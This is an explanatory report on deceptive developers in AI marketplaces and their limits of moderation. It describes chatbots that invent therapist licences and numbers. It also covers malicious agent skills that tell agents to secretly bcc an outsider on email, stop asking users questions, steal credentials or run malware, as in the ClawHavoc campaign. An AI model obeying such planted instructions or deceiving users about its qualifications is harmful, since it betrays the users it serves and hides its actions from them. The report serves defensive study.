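# Deceptive developers on AI marketplaces and the limits of moderation after publication

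## How AI marketplaces work

An AI marketplace is a store, directory or registry where outside developers publish assistants, apps or add-on skills for other people to use, much like a mobile app store. The company that runs it supplies the audience and often the AI model, while developers supply specialised products. Users choose among listings, which are pages that show a product's name, description, developer and, in many cases, ratings or usage counts. Users often know nothing about the developer beyond what the listing shows, but they may give the product private questions, documents, access to accounts or free use of a computer.

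Some developers break this trust, either deliberately or by accident. Marketplaces try to catch both kinds of breach by checking listings before they become available (pre-publication review) and by finding and removing listings that are already public (post-hoc moderation).

### Three kinds of marketplace

The GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI offer hosted chat assistants, which run on the marketplace's own systems. To make one, a developer configures an existing chatbot, mainly by writing instructions, the text (often hidden from the user) that tells the assistant how to behave. This takes no programming, and the number of assistants grew quickly. OpenAI calls its configured versions of ChatGPT custom GPTs. According to its *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had created over 3 million of them by the time the store opened in January 2024, two months after they were announced. That figure includes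 assistants that people kept to themselves. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) collected 786,036 assistants from six stores over five months, 663,119 of them from the GPT Store.

Connected apps link a chatbot to a service run by someone else, such as a grocery shop or a file store. OpenAI has accepted outside developers' submissions to ChatGPT's app directory since December 17, 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The conversation takes place in ChatGPT, but the app's code usually runs on the developer's server. ChatGPT reaches that server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. OpenAI has since made apps part of plugins, which can include connected apps, skills or both (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*). Users now find all of them in one plugin directory.

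An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads and follows with its user's permissions. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw carry out these tasks on the user's own computer. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, and the web company Vercel runs skills.sh, which serves many different agents. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,412 skills on ClawHub, 86,800 on skills.sh and 36,109 on a third marketplace, SkillsDirectory, on March 9, 2026. These totals overlap because the marketplaces often point to the same projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 44% of the ClawHub skills included at least one script, compared with 12% to 16% of those from the other sources.

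### The retirement of custom GPTs

Much of the early research on deceptive listings concerns custom GPTs, which OpenAI is now withdrawing. Owners of personal accounts, free or paid, can no longer create or publish them but can still use existing ones. Affected Enterprise workspaces, which are accounts for large organisations, lost the ability to create them on October 26, 2026. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* sets December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for these workspaces. Those with an approved deferral, and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until February 2027. The transition covers every ChatGPT plan, but OpenAI refers users on other plans to notices in their accounts for details.

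Whether a custom GPT is retired depends on the workspace where it was made. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace will retire for everyone, including people who use it from a personal account. Its creator may be able to move the instructions and reference files into a plugin, after which the original GPT becomes read-only. Users of the old GPT are not guaranteed access to the new plugin.

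### From developer to user

Suppose a developer built a custom GPT to help people fill in tax forms, when new GPTs could still be created. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, the developer writes a name, a description and a few sample questions for users to see. The developer also writes instructions and can upload up to 20 reference files, turn on capabilities such as web search, and add "actions", which connect the assistant to an outside service. The developer and OpenAI both hold this whole configuration, but the public does not. Developers can let colleagues view a GPT's settings, though OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* rules that option out for GPTs in the store.

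To submit the assistant, the developer picks a category, confirms that it meets OpenAI's policies and may have to complete a builder profile. OpenAI can verify a developer with a personal account through billing details or proof that they own a web domain. Each public action also needs a link to a privacy policy. OpenAI therefore has some evidence of who is publishing, and the user sees a name or a website, but none of this shows that the developer knows anything about tax.

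Review comes next. At the store's launch, OpenAI described a mix of human and automated review. On its current help page, it mentions only automatic checks, which a GPT may go through before it is shared more widely. If the checks block the tax helper, the developer can change it and try again, appeal where that option exists, or keep it for private use.

Once live, the assistant has a public page with its name, icon, description, category, capabilities and sample questions, along with any ratings and details from the builder profile. Users could find it through search, by category or on a leaderboard of popular and trending GPTs. They can't see its instructions, though this policy varies by store. FlowGPT, another store for hosted assistants, lets developers choose whether to share their instructions, and Hou and colleagues obtained them for 73% of its assistants. They obtained instructions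 for 37% of assistants on Poe and 3.5% on the GPT Store, where they had to reverse-engineer them slowly, within limits on how often they could query the assistants.

The developer cannot read users' chats, but actions can send data from them to outside services. If the tax helper calls such a service, relevant parts of what the user typed may go to it, sometimes after ChatGPT has asked for approval. OpenAI states that it does not audit or control how these services use or store the data. If the developer also runs the service, they can receive income figures that the user typed into the chat.

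Developers can edit a GPT after publishing it by working on a draft and selecting "Update" to make it live. They can change the instructions without changing the name or description, so a returning user has no obvious way to notice.

Users who notice something wrong can report the assistant. If OpenAI restricts it from sharing, it emails the developer, who may appeal. During the appeal, the developer may still be able to use the GPT privately but cannot edit or share it, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. Other people learn very little about removals, since an assistant removed by a store looks much the same from outside as one deleted by its developer. Over five months of data collection, Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 assistants disappear from the six stores and judged that 132 of them were probably removed for policy violations.

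The same tax helper would go through a stricter review as a connected app. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a verified individual or business identity, automated checks of the package, and proof that the developer controls the server's domain. Reviewers receive a test account, a video, five test cases in which the app should act, and three in which it should not. They can see the app working instead of only checking its description, but the developer writes the test cases. After approval, the developer decides when to publish.

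A user connecting the app first sees its privacy policy and the types of data it may receive. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, this data may include relevant parts of the conversation, the user's approximate location and, if the feature is on, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user. OpenAI scans the server daily for changes to the app's tools. Changes that pass go live automatically, and a tool whose update fails keeps its earlier approved description. New text or skills in the package require a new upload. However, the program that handles each request runs on the developer's server, so OpenAI can examine what the tools declare and how they respond but does not hold the code. The user can disconnect the app at any time, which ends its access immediately.

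### Hosting and indexing

As an agent skill, the tax helper would be a text file of instructions, perhaps with some scripts. Unlike with a custom GPT, the user can usually read everything before installing it. But the skill runs on the user's machine, so the marketplace does not observe it after installation. For example, skills.sh counts installations but collects nothing from the sessions that follow.

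How much a marketplace can do about a bad skill depends on where the skill's files are stored. ClawHub stores each version a developer uploads, and users download it from there. On skills.sh, developers keep their skills in GitHub repositories, and a skill is listed once people install it. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, an undated account of the system, calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry". SkillsDirectory also links to outside repositories, but it moderates submissions.

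A host can check files before any user receives them. On skills.sh, however, the first installation triggers the review, according to Vercel. Anthropic's model Claude reads the skill's text files and labels the skill safe or suspicious. Later installations trigger a new review only if the contents have changed. The first person to install a new or altered skill may therefore receive it before Claude has labeled it.

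A marketplace that hosts its own files has more control over a harmful listing than one that links to files elsewhere. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, ban the account behind it, and restore the listing if it was flagged by mistake. Downloads come from ClawHub's own store, so blocking a listing there stops downloads from that source. On skills.sh, Vercel can remove a suspicious skill from rankings and search results, but the page stays reachable by direct link, with a warning. The site excludes a skill entirely if it fails every audit by the outside security firms that work with skills.sh. In either case, the files remain on GitHub, where anyone with the address can still download them.

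An index can also go out of date without any action by the marketplace. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 indexed skills were no longer in the repositories their listings pointed to. Most of these broken listings are only a nuisance, but seven abandoned repositories were more serious because an outsider could take them over and supply new files under the old listings. These seven affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A user would see a listing with a reassuring history but receive files from someone who had no part in it. A host that keeps its own copy avoids this particular problem, although it still has to recognise a malicious upload before it can block one.

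Both sites steer users toward popular skills. Vercel ranks skills on skills.sh by installation count, and OpenClaw lets ClawHub's users sort by downloads, stars, installations or recent trend, and hide skills marked suspicious. Within days of launching skills.sh, Vercel saw people trying to inflate their counts.

### Four kinds of case

When a marketplace finds a worrying listing, it still has to work out what kind of developer published it. Some developers deceive their users. Holzbauer and colleagues cite malicious skills that tried to steal private information from the Macs of the people who installed them.

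Other developers openly offer users help that the marketplace prohibits. An assistant advertised as a writer of phishing emails does not mislead its users. It harms the people who receive the emails, and satisfied users have no reason to report it.

Careless developers can create security risks without intending harm. Among the 238,180 distinct skills that Holzbauer and colleagues gathered from the three marketplaces and GitHub, they found 12 working credentials, including four for the chip company NVIDIA's services and two for MongoDB databases. The developers had left them in files that anyone could download, so a stranger could have used them to access the corresponding services.

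Some honest developers publish tools that look dangerous. A skill for security testers may explain how to break into a system, read stored settings and contact outside services, as an attacker's skill might. Vercel tells its automated reviewer to accept such things and to check whether a user could read the skill and understand what it will do. Scanners are software that labels a listing safe or suspicious based on its text, code, links or test behaviour. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 cases flagged by scanners with the GitHub project around each one, and only 15 still looked suspicious. They treat this comparison as a way to sort alerts, and it cannot prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. But a marketplace that had removed every flagged skill would very probably have removed a lot of legitimate work.

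A false positive is an honest listing that a scanner or reviewer flags as malicious. Precision is the share of flagged listings that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious listings that the scanner or reviewer flags.

A scanner can have high recall but poor precision when malicious listings are rare. In a marketplace with 10,000 listings, 100 of them malicious, a scanner might flag 90 of the malicious listings and 5% of the honest ones. Its recall would be 90%, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 honest listings. Only 90 of the 585 flagged listings would be malicious, a precision of about 15%.

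## How listings mislead users

Most of what a user sees in a listing comes from the developer, who writes the description and chooses which website to display. The marketplace adds ratings and usage counts, which look more independent but depend on what other users do. Any of these can lead users to trust a product more than they should. Listings can also contain false claims that the developer didn't write, because software generates part of the listing on some marketplaces, and the AI model behind an assistant can generate qualifications that nobody gave it.

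### Names and brands

A familiar brand name lets an unknown developer borrow another company's reputation. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 agent skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in January 2026. They ran suspicious skills in isolation, reviewed the results by hand, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. One developer had published 85 of these, which imitated 85 brands from 15 industries, including financial services, healthcare and office software.

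The developer worked from a template that put the same 26 lines in all 85 skills, including the slogan "Your credentials, your choice" and a promise never to transmit credentials, the passwords and access keys that a program needs to use someone's account. The promise was false. Liu and colleagues found that 83 of the 85 skills both harvested credentials and downloaded a program from elsewhere and ran it on the user's computer. A careful user who read the documentation before installing would have been reassured that their credentials were safe.

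The template also let the developer imitate so many brands with little effort. The developer tailored the visible parts of the skills to each brand but mostly reused the hidden text that manipulates the agent. Only 13% of that text was brand-specific. Someone looking at one listing could not notice the repetition, but a marketplace can compare its listings. Liu and colleagues argue that doing so when developers submit skills could have eliminated the whole campaign with very little effort.

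These figures describe one campaign, whose 85 skills make up 54% of the confirmed malicious skills but less than 0.1% of all skills in the collection. They are good evidence of how far one developer can take brand imitation, but not of how many developers try it.

Plain names can mislead users just as famous ones can. Another malicious skill in the collection, "math-calculator", gave an outsider control of the user's computer. "AI Truthfulness Enforcer" posed as a safety tool while its text tried to override the agent's existing rules. The skills with the most harmful features tended to have innocent names like these. Users couldn't judge a skill by the length of its main file either, because length had almost no correlation with the number of harmful features.

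### Descriptions

An assistant's description may not match the instructions it follows. Hou and colleagues tried to measure this mismatch, but they had instructions for only about 7% of the assistants in their collection. They could compare the two texts for 42,892 assistants from FlowGPT, the GPT Store and Poe.

Hou and colleagues used Llama3-8B, a small language model, to compare each assistant's description with its instructions and score whether the two concerned the same task and agreed on the details. A score of 0 meant that they described completely different tasks, and 1 meant that the instructions were a precise extension of the description. The researchers treated any score below 0.6 as inconsistent. By this standard, 15,146 assistants, or 35% of those compared, had misleading descriptions. The rate was 30% on the GPT Store, 34% on FlowGPT and 53% on Poe.

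A low score does not show that a developer meant to deceive anyone. Suppose the description of the tax helper from the previous section promises help with "all your tax forms", but its instructions cover only one country's income tax. The mismatch could cost a user money, yet the developer may just have written a lazy description. If the instructions also tell the assistant to steer every user toward the developer's paid service, the description conceals something the user would want to know. Either version could score below 0.6. Among the lower-scoring assistants, the most common problems were mismatched details (2,098 assistants) and missing information (1,440). Relatively few were classified as having malicious intent, although Hou and colleagues point out that this comparison was not designed to detect it.

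In one of the much clearer cases, an assistant on FlowGPT was described as "the most secure AI source", while its instructions contained complete code for spreading viruses. Another had a short, garbled greeting as its description, but it was instructed to accept dangerous requests, including for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. It is unclear whom these descriptions were meant to fool. People looking for malware may have known what they were getting, in which case the bland wording served mainly to avoid the store's attention.

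In a separate test, Hou and colleagues found harmful content in the instructions of 57% of the mismatched assistants, compared with 28% of all assistants whose instructions they had. A mismatch therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, but most of the harmful content concerned sex, violence or profanity. The list of suspect words included "love", "fight" and "power", so the test could flag a romantic or violent role-play character that didn't deceive anyone. FlowGPT, where such content was most common, also supplied 58% of the assistants in the comparison.

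The 35% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI marketplaces as a whole. The sample included only assistants whose instructions were public, on FlowGPT and Poe, or whose instructions the researchers had managed to extract, on the GPT Store. Developers with something to hide have good reason to keep their instructions private, so the true rate could be higher. But FlowGPT and Poe supplied 71% of the sample and had higher rates than the much larger GPT Store, which pushes the combined figure up.

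### Professional credentials

People seeking health advice may care more about whether a qualified person is behind an assistant than about what it can do. Some listings on hosted chat marketplaces explicitly claim a qualification. The Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) documents many examples. The federation and 21 other groups sent this complaint to state attorneys general, licensing boards and the Federal Trade Commission in June 2025. It concerns Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots that people can use through Instagram.

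The groups searched Character.AI for licensed therapists and found a character with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) and 46 million interactions. They also found a "licensed trauma therapist" with over 800,000 interactions and around sixty other therapy-related characters. Meta's listings had softer taglines, such as "your trusted ear, always here", but the Meta chatbot the groups tested soon claimed licences in Washington DC, New York, Maryland and 33 other jurisdictions. It also offered a "secure link" to verify them, which led to a page that did not exist.

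The groups then tested the Character.AI therapist that had logged 46 million interactions. It claimed two counselling credentials, but when the tester asked for a licence number, it replied that professional ethics prevented it from giving one. The excuse was false and gave the user a plausible reason to stop checking. The chatbot also promised that anything the user shared would be confidential unless a court required disclosure. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Character.AI's own terms and privacy policy let the company use what people type for many purposes, including product development and marketing.

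A false claim to be a "licensed therapist" can come from the developer, who writes it in a tagline, or from the AI model. The groups created a "Trauma therapist" character and stated in its description that it was unlicensed. A tester then told the character they were glad it was licensed and asked for details. The chatbot claimed a licence in North Carolina and supplied a number. The question was leading, but the answer still contradicted the character's description. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* describes similar conversations on Meta AI Studio, both with other people's chatbots and with the reporter's own. When pressed, most of the therapy chatbots gave licence numbers and degrees as part of an invented back story.

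Marketplaces also generate some of the listing text. To make a chatbot on Meta AI Studio, a developer describes what it does in up to 1,000 characters. Meta's software then generates a name and a tagline, and the developer can ask for alternatives. A person with no medical training can therefore publish a therapist chatbot under a name and tagline that Meta's software generated.

Many misleading listings may have started as fiction. On Character.AI, a role-playing site, some listings read like the opening of a scene. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) concerns a character called Emilie, whose description was "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The character had about 45,500 interactions by April 17, 2026. According to the petition, a state investigator found it by searching for "psychiatry" and told it he felt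 sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It said that assessing whether medication could help was within its remit as a doctor. When the investigator asked about a Pennsylvania licence, it claimed to have one and gave a number that the state calls invalid.

A user who came for role-play might take all of this as part of the fiction, but someone with real symptoms might believe it. The chatbot stayed in character even when the investigator asked a factual question about its licence. Character.AI and Meta show some notices that the user is talking to an AI system, but the Consumer Federation of America considers them inconsistent and short-lived. Such notices might not correct the mistake anyway, because a person can know that they are talking to software and still believe that a qualified clinician has approved it.

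State authorities have mostly pursued the companies that run these marketplaces. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children*, a release dated August 18, 2025, announced that Paxton had sent both companies formal demands for information to determine whether they had broken Texas consumer protection laws. In the release, his office alleges that AI chatbots impersonate licensed professionals, fabricate qualifications, and promise confidentiality while the companies log and exploit what users type.

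Pennsylvania went further and sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Its petition, filed on May 1, 2026, accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully by allowing a character, Emilie, to present itself as a licensed doctor. The person who created Emilie is not a defendant. The state wants a court order to stop companion chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Other states have changed their laws, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

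One practical reason to hold the company responsible is that, if the model makes up the licence number, removing one character does little, because the next doctor character can do the same. A month after the Pennsylvania suit, White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, reported on a test of popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Doctor characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. The reporter used a ready-made character where possible and otherwise generated one by typing a description. Where the reporter generated the character, no outside developer had set out to deceive anybody.

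### Developer profiles and links

A developer's profile can mislead users even though some of it is hard to fake. On the GPT Store, developers could link a website and accounts on LinkedIn, GitHub and X after proving that they controlled them. Such proof is weak evidence of honesty, because criminals who run a phishing site, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, can prove that they control its web address just as a bank can.

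Shen, Shen and colleagues studied these profiles on a large scale in *GPTRACKER*, using a system of the same name that they built to collect public information about custom GPTs. Because the GPT Store's homepage displayed only about 200 GPTs, they searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and repeated the process every two weeks. After 16 rounds between March 26 and October 23, 2024, they had collected 755,297 GPTs.

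Linked social accounts were a poor sign of good conduct. Shen and colleagues identified 1,634 developers whose GPTs openly offered prohibited help. About 7.8% of them had linked a LinkedIn account, compared with 5.5% of other developers. For GitHub, the figures were 6.2% and 2.7%. The differences are small, and developers who advertised so openly may have wanted the publicity. Still, a user who saw a linked account as a sign of respectability would have been slightly more likely to pick one of them.

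The researchers also looked for developers who concealed their intentions. They extracted 26,275 domains from the GPTs' public information, visited each one to see whether it redirected elsewhere, and checked all the addresses with VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 90 security companies. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four companies did, and 50 domains met this standard. These domains belonged to 50 developers and appeared on 446 GPTs, about 6 in every 10,000 of those collected. VirusTotal labeled 33 of the domains as phishing, 28 as malware and 2 as spam, and some received more than one label.

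Half of the 50 developers had a single GPT, but others published many, which gave their link more chances to appear in search results. One developer made 21 GPTs under different names, all promoting the same supposed AI trading platform. They were aimed at people interested in quantum computing, AI or cryptocurrency, and at German speakers. The descriptions promised free registration, high profits and a bonus, and used upward-pointing arrows to direct readers to the link beside the developer's name. VirusTotal classified the displayed domain as harmless, but it redirected visitors to a domain labelled as phishing. The listing served as a free advertisement for the site, so the scheme could work even if the chatbot did nothing harmful.

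A second developer made 80 GPTs for unrelated purposes, including a coding assistant, a logo maker and an AI news service. None of these subjects would make a user suspicious. On each listing, the developer's name linked to the same website, which VirusTotal labelled as malware. The GPTs connected with the site had 139,435 interactions in total.

This figure counts interactions with the GPTs, not victims. One person can account for many interactions, and the researchers had no record of how many people clicked the link or whether the site harmed them. The site is only suspected of being malicious, and the developer may not have known of any problem, because attackers can also compromise an honest person's website. The figure does show that a large audience had the link in view. If all the interactions were with this set of 80 GPTs, those GPTs averaged roughly 1,700 each, while 89% of ordinary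 GPTs had 100 or fewer.

The number of links that look malicious depends heavily on how many security companies have to agree. Hou and colleagues examined 7,623 domains that developers used as their names, nearly all on the GPT Store, and flagged the 677 (9%) that at least one company on VirusTotal considered malicious or suspicious. In another study, Shen and colleagues required at least four companies to agree and flagged 0.2% of domains. Google Safe Browsing, which maintains its own list of dangerous sites, flagged none of the domains in the first study and three in the second. The lower threshold probably catches more bad sites, but it also casts suspicion on many more developers.

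The developers behind those 677 domains had published 4,264 assistants. Hou and colleagues detected malicious intent in only 106 of them, or 2.5%, and concluded that a developer's domain is an unreliable guide to whether an assistant is safe. But their test relied mainly on instructions, which they had for very few assistants on the GPT Store. It also looked for harmful text, which the logo maker and the coding assistant might not have contained, since an assistant can behave as described while its listing sends people to a dangerous website.

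Scanning domains reveals nothing about a GPT that displays no link. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss such a GPT if its description also looked innocent. They considered chatting with every GPT instead, but under OpenAI's usage limits, sending just one message to each would have taken four to six years. They also scanned links to the outside services that some GPTs call during a conversation, 90 from GPTs that openly offered prohibited help and 500 from a random sample of others. VirusTotal flagged none of them, but scanning an address cannot show what a service will send back when someone uses it.

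### Ratings and usage counts

Ratings and usage counts come from other users, so they can seem more trustworthy than anything the developer writes. GPT Store users could rate a GPT on a five-step scale from "bad" to "excellent", and the listing showed the average. Shen and colleagues found that GPTs openly offering prohibited help had lower ratings and fewer reviews, on average, than others. This gave users only a little warning, because about 68% of these GPTs had no reviews. Even the types of prohibited help with the lowest average ratings, pornography at 3.66 out of 5 and privacy violations at 3.86, would not look alarming on a listing.

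Ratings mostly measure whether users got what they wanted. A user who asks for a logo and gets a good one may leave five stars without ever clicking the developer's link. Another may rate a warm, attentive therapist character highly because they believe it is licensed. The abuses in this section work best when users notice nothing wrong, so ratings are unlikely to reflect them.

High usage counts can also mislead users, because harmful apps can be popular. The most popular GPT that Shen and colleagues classified as misused offered to disguise AI-written text so that detection software would not recognise it. It had 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th in the world in the store's Writing category. On Character.AI, Hou and colleagues found 469 characters whose instructions contained harmful content. Of these, 55% had more than 5,000 interactions, and the most popular had nearly 32 million.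 The researchers found these characters by searching for suspect words, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common such characters are.

A developer who inflates a usage count, as some people tried to do on skills.sh, makes the listing more reassuring to users and more prominent.

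## Skills that steal data or turn an agent against its user

A deceptive custom GPT can mislead users, collect what they type and direct them to dangerous websites. A malicious agent skill can do all of this and also act on the user's computer, because the agent that follows it can usually open files, run programs and use the user's connected accounts.

### What a skill can reach

The software that runs an agent might not limit a skill to the job in its description. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, which ran on their developers' servers and could perform only operations the developers had declared in advance. (The plugins OpenAI offers now are a different product.) The shared standard for agent skills lets a developer list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require anyone to enforce the list. Claude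 Code takes the list into account, while Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

Someone who installs an image converter may therefore approve only what its description promises but give it access to whatever the agent can reach, in every later session, without being asked again. Li and colleagues call this the consent gap. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated the danger with a skill that claimed to make GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypted the computer's files while the agent received a normal result. The agent could not notice this because an agent that runs a skill's script normally sees only the output, not the code.

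The written part of a skill is also dangerous, because an agent may follow malicious instructions in it. An agent reads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts. If a request seems to match one, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them. Many defences against malicious text depend on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, such as a web page that the agent should read but not obey. These defences don't carry over to skills, according to *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026). A skill consists of instructions, so a malicious command sits among legitimate ones and has the same authority.

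How much damage a malicious skill can do depends on where the agent runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's hosted service for developers but can have the user's full access under Claude Code. Claude Code now offers optional modes that restrict access to files and the network. AI models also differ in how they respond to the same malicious skill.

Reports from two security companies, Antiy's *ClawHavoc* and Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), describe a weather skill that appeared on ClawHub in early 2026. Once installed, the skill had the agent's usual access to the user's computer. When the user asked about the weather, the agent could load the skill and run its script. The script fetched a real forecast from a public weather site and emailed it to the user. It also read a settings file in which OpenClaw keeps keys to paid AI services, and sent the contents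 to an outside address. The user saw nothing wrong, but whoever received the keys could use those services in the user's name.

Deleting the skill would not have undone the theft, because the outsider would still have had the keys. Li and colleagues describe how other skills can add their own instructions to files that the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent then keeps following those instructions after the user has removed the skill.

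### A search through 98,380 skills

Malicious skills are hard to count because legitimate ones often do similar things. Liu and colleagues, who found the 85 brand-imitating skills, addressed this by narrowing their collection in stages.

The researchers first searched the text and scripts of the 98,380 skills they had gathered in January 2026 for 14 warning patterns, including reading stored passwords, sending data to outside addresses and running downloaded code. Text-matching rules can find many of these patterns in scripts, but a malicious request in ordinary prose can take almost any wording, so they also had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, look for attempts to manipulate the agent. This static analysis, which examined the skills without running them, flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

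Next, the researchers ran all 4,287 skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a malicious program can't harm anyone. They planted fake passwords and keys and recorded which files each skill opened and which addresses it contacted. They ran each skill several times with different requests, under a 60-second limit. Of these skills, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the fake credentials to an outsider or contacting an address that their documentation didn't mention.

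Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 skills, comparing what each did with what its documentation described. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the others were legitimate tools with security-related functions.

The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 of the 4,130 skills they had flagged but not confirmed, and found that 1.9% were attacks the sandbox had missed because they needed more than one session. If the sample is typical, the unconfirmed skills included about 80 such attacks. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't activated within the time limit, so the researchers couldn't tell what those skills would do. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

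Etteib and colleagues found a similar rate with a different method. They scanned about 134,000 skills from LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub with software that picks out the passages most likely to draw an agent's attention, then has a language model judge them. Human reviewers confirmed 131 skills as malicious, about 0.1% of the total, and 82 of these were disguised as harmless. This is also a minimum, because the software looked mainly for malicious instructions and wasn't built to find malicious code.

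### Data thieves and agent hijackers

Liu and colleagues sorted most of the 157 malicious skills they studied into two types. They classed 110 as data thieves, which downloaded and ran outside code but did not try to override the agent's other instructions. Most of these also collected passwords or access keys. Another 16 were agent hijackers, which tried to override the agent's instructions but did not run downloaded code. Eight skills both ran downloaded code and tried to override the agent's instructions, and 23 did neither.

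The two types are defined more by method than by outcome. A workflow tool called Flow Nexus searched the folders where developers often keep their keys, collected credentials, and sent them to an address disguised as an analytics service. Although it stole data, it falls outside both types because Liu and colleagues did not record it running downloaded code or overriding instructions. One developer was responsible for at least 75 of the 110 data thieves. Of that developer's 85 brand-imitating skills, 83 ran downloaded code, and at most eight of those could have belonged to the mixed group.

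The clearest example of hijacking is an email skill whose instructions told the agent to bcc an outsider on the user's messages, without asking permission or mentioning it in conversation. If the agent obeyed, the user would see it writing and sending emails as usual. The recipients wouldn't see the extra address either, so the skill would expose their correspondence along with the user's.

This attack needed no malware or stolen password, because the agent already had permission to send email and the skill only changed who received it. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent that follows instructions will carry out such instructions even though a human developer who read them would not. Another skill, Slack Bridge, went further and banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. An agent that obeyed would have had no easy way to check whether the user wanted what it was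 doing.

A few skills attacked the software around the agent. One sent all of the agent's requests to its AI model through an outsider's server, where the outsider could read every prompt and document they contained. Another copied a legitimate skill for making presentations almost exactly, and its output looked the same. Its developer had added three lines to a 484-line file, telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

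Liu and colleagues labelled 632 problems in the 157 skills, an average of four each. They found 84.2% of these in the main instruction file and only 8.5% in scripts, with the rest mostly in configuration files. A scanner that reads only scripts would therefore miss most of the problems. A problem in the instruction file can still involve code, because a written instruction can tell the agent to download and run a program. Only about a third of the problems were what Liu and colleagues call instruction-level attacks, such as overriding rules or steering the agent's decisions. The brand-imitation campaign distorts the totals because it supplied 59% of all the labelled problems.

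Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157 malicious skills, meaning that these skills did something their public descriptions gave no reason to expect. Most often, they contacted an internet address that the documentation didn't mention. Only 15 skills had deliberately scrambled code, so most attackers seem to have relied on leaving things out of the description.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

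The best-known attack on a skill marketplace, which Koi named ClawHavoc, took place on ClawHub in early 2026. According to Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on January 27, and a few more followed over the next two days. They posed mainly as tools for cryptocurrency traders. On January 31, the attackers began publishing many more. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from a single account called hightower6eu. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

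The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for or mistype. In its first audit, Koi found 111 malicious skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, 57 that offered to summarise or download YouTube videos, 28 that promised to keep software up to date, and 29 with names resembling ClawHub's own. The attackers also published the same skill many times with a different random ending on its name, so removing one copy left the others in place. OpenSourceMalware lists 28 copies of one automatic updater.

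Most of these skills used a false prerequisite. Their documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long, described a useful tool but claimed that it needed a helper program, which was the malware. On Macs it was usually Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords, browser data, private chats and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi reports that criminals sell access to it for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the attackers didn't need to know how to write such a program.

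Antiy thinks the trick worked partly because people who use AI agents are used to complicated installations. Many OpenClaw users are programmers who would be wary of a strange email attachment but see nothing odd in a tool that requires installing another one. They also know how to follow the steps, whereas a less technical user might give up.

Checking the skills' own files might not have helped. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one of the skills, which posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. No antivirus program flagged it, because the package contained almost no code and the harmful program was stored elsewhere.

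Popularity was also an unreliable sign of safety. Li and colleagues report that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered it. By early February, hightower6eu's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to OpenSourceMalware. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from another account. Neither figure is a count of victims, because some downloads may have been fake and the malware could run only after the user or their agent completed the false setup.

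Early reports gave very different totals for the number of malicious skills:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Koi | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub when Koi checked |
| February 2 | VirusTotal | 314 | One account, hightower6eu |
| February 3 | OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Seven accounts |
| February 5 | Antiy | 1,184 | ClawHub's historical repository |
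| February 16 | Koi | 824 | ClawHub after it had grown to over 10,700 skills |

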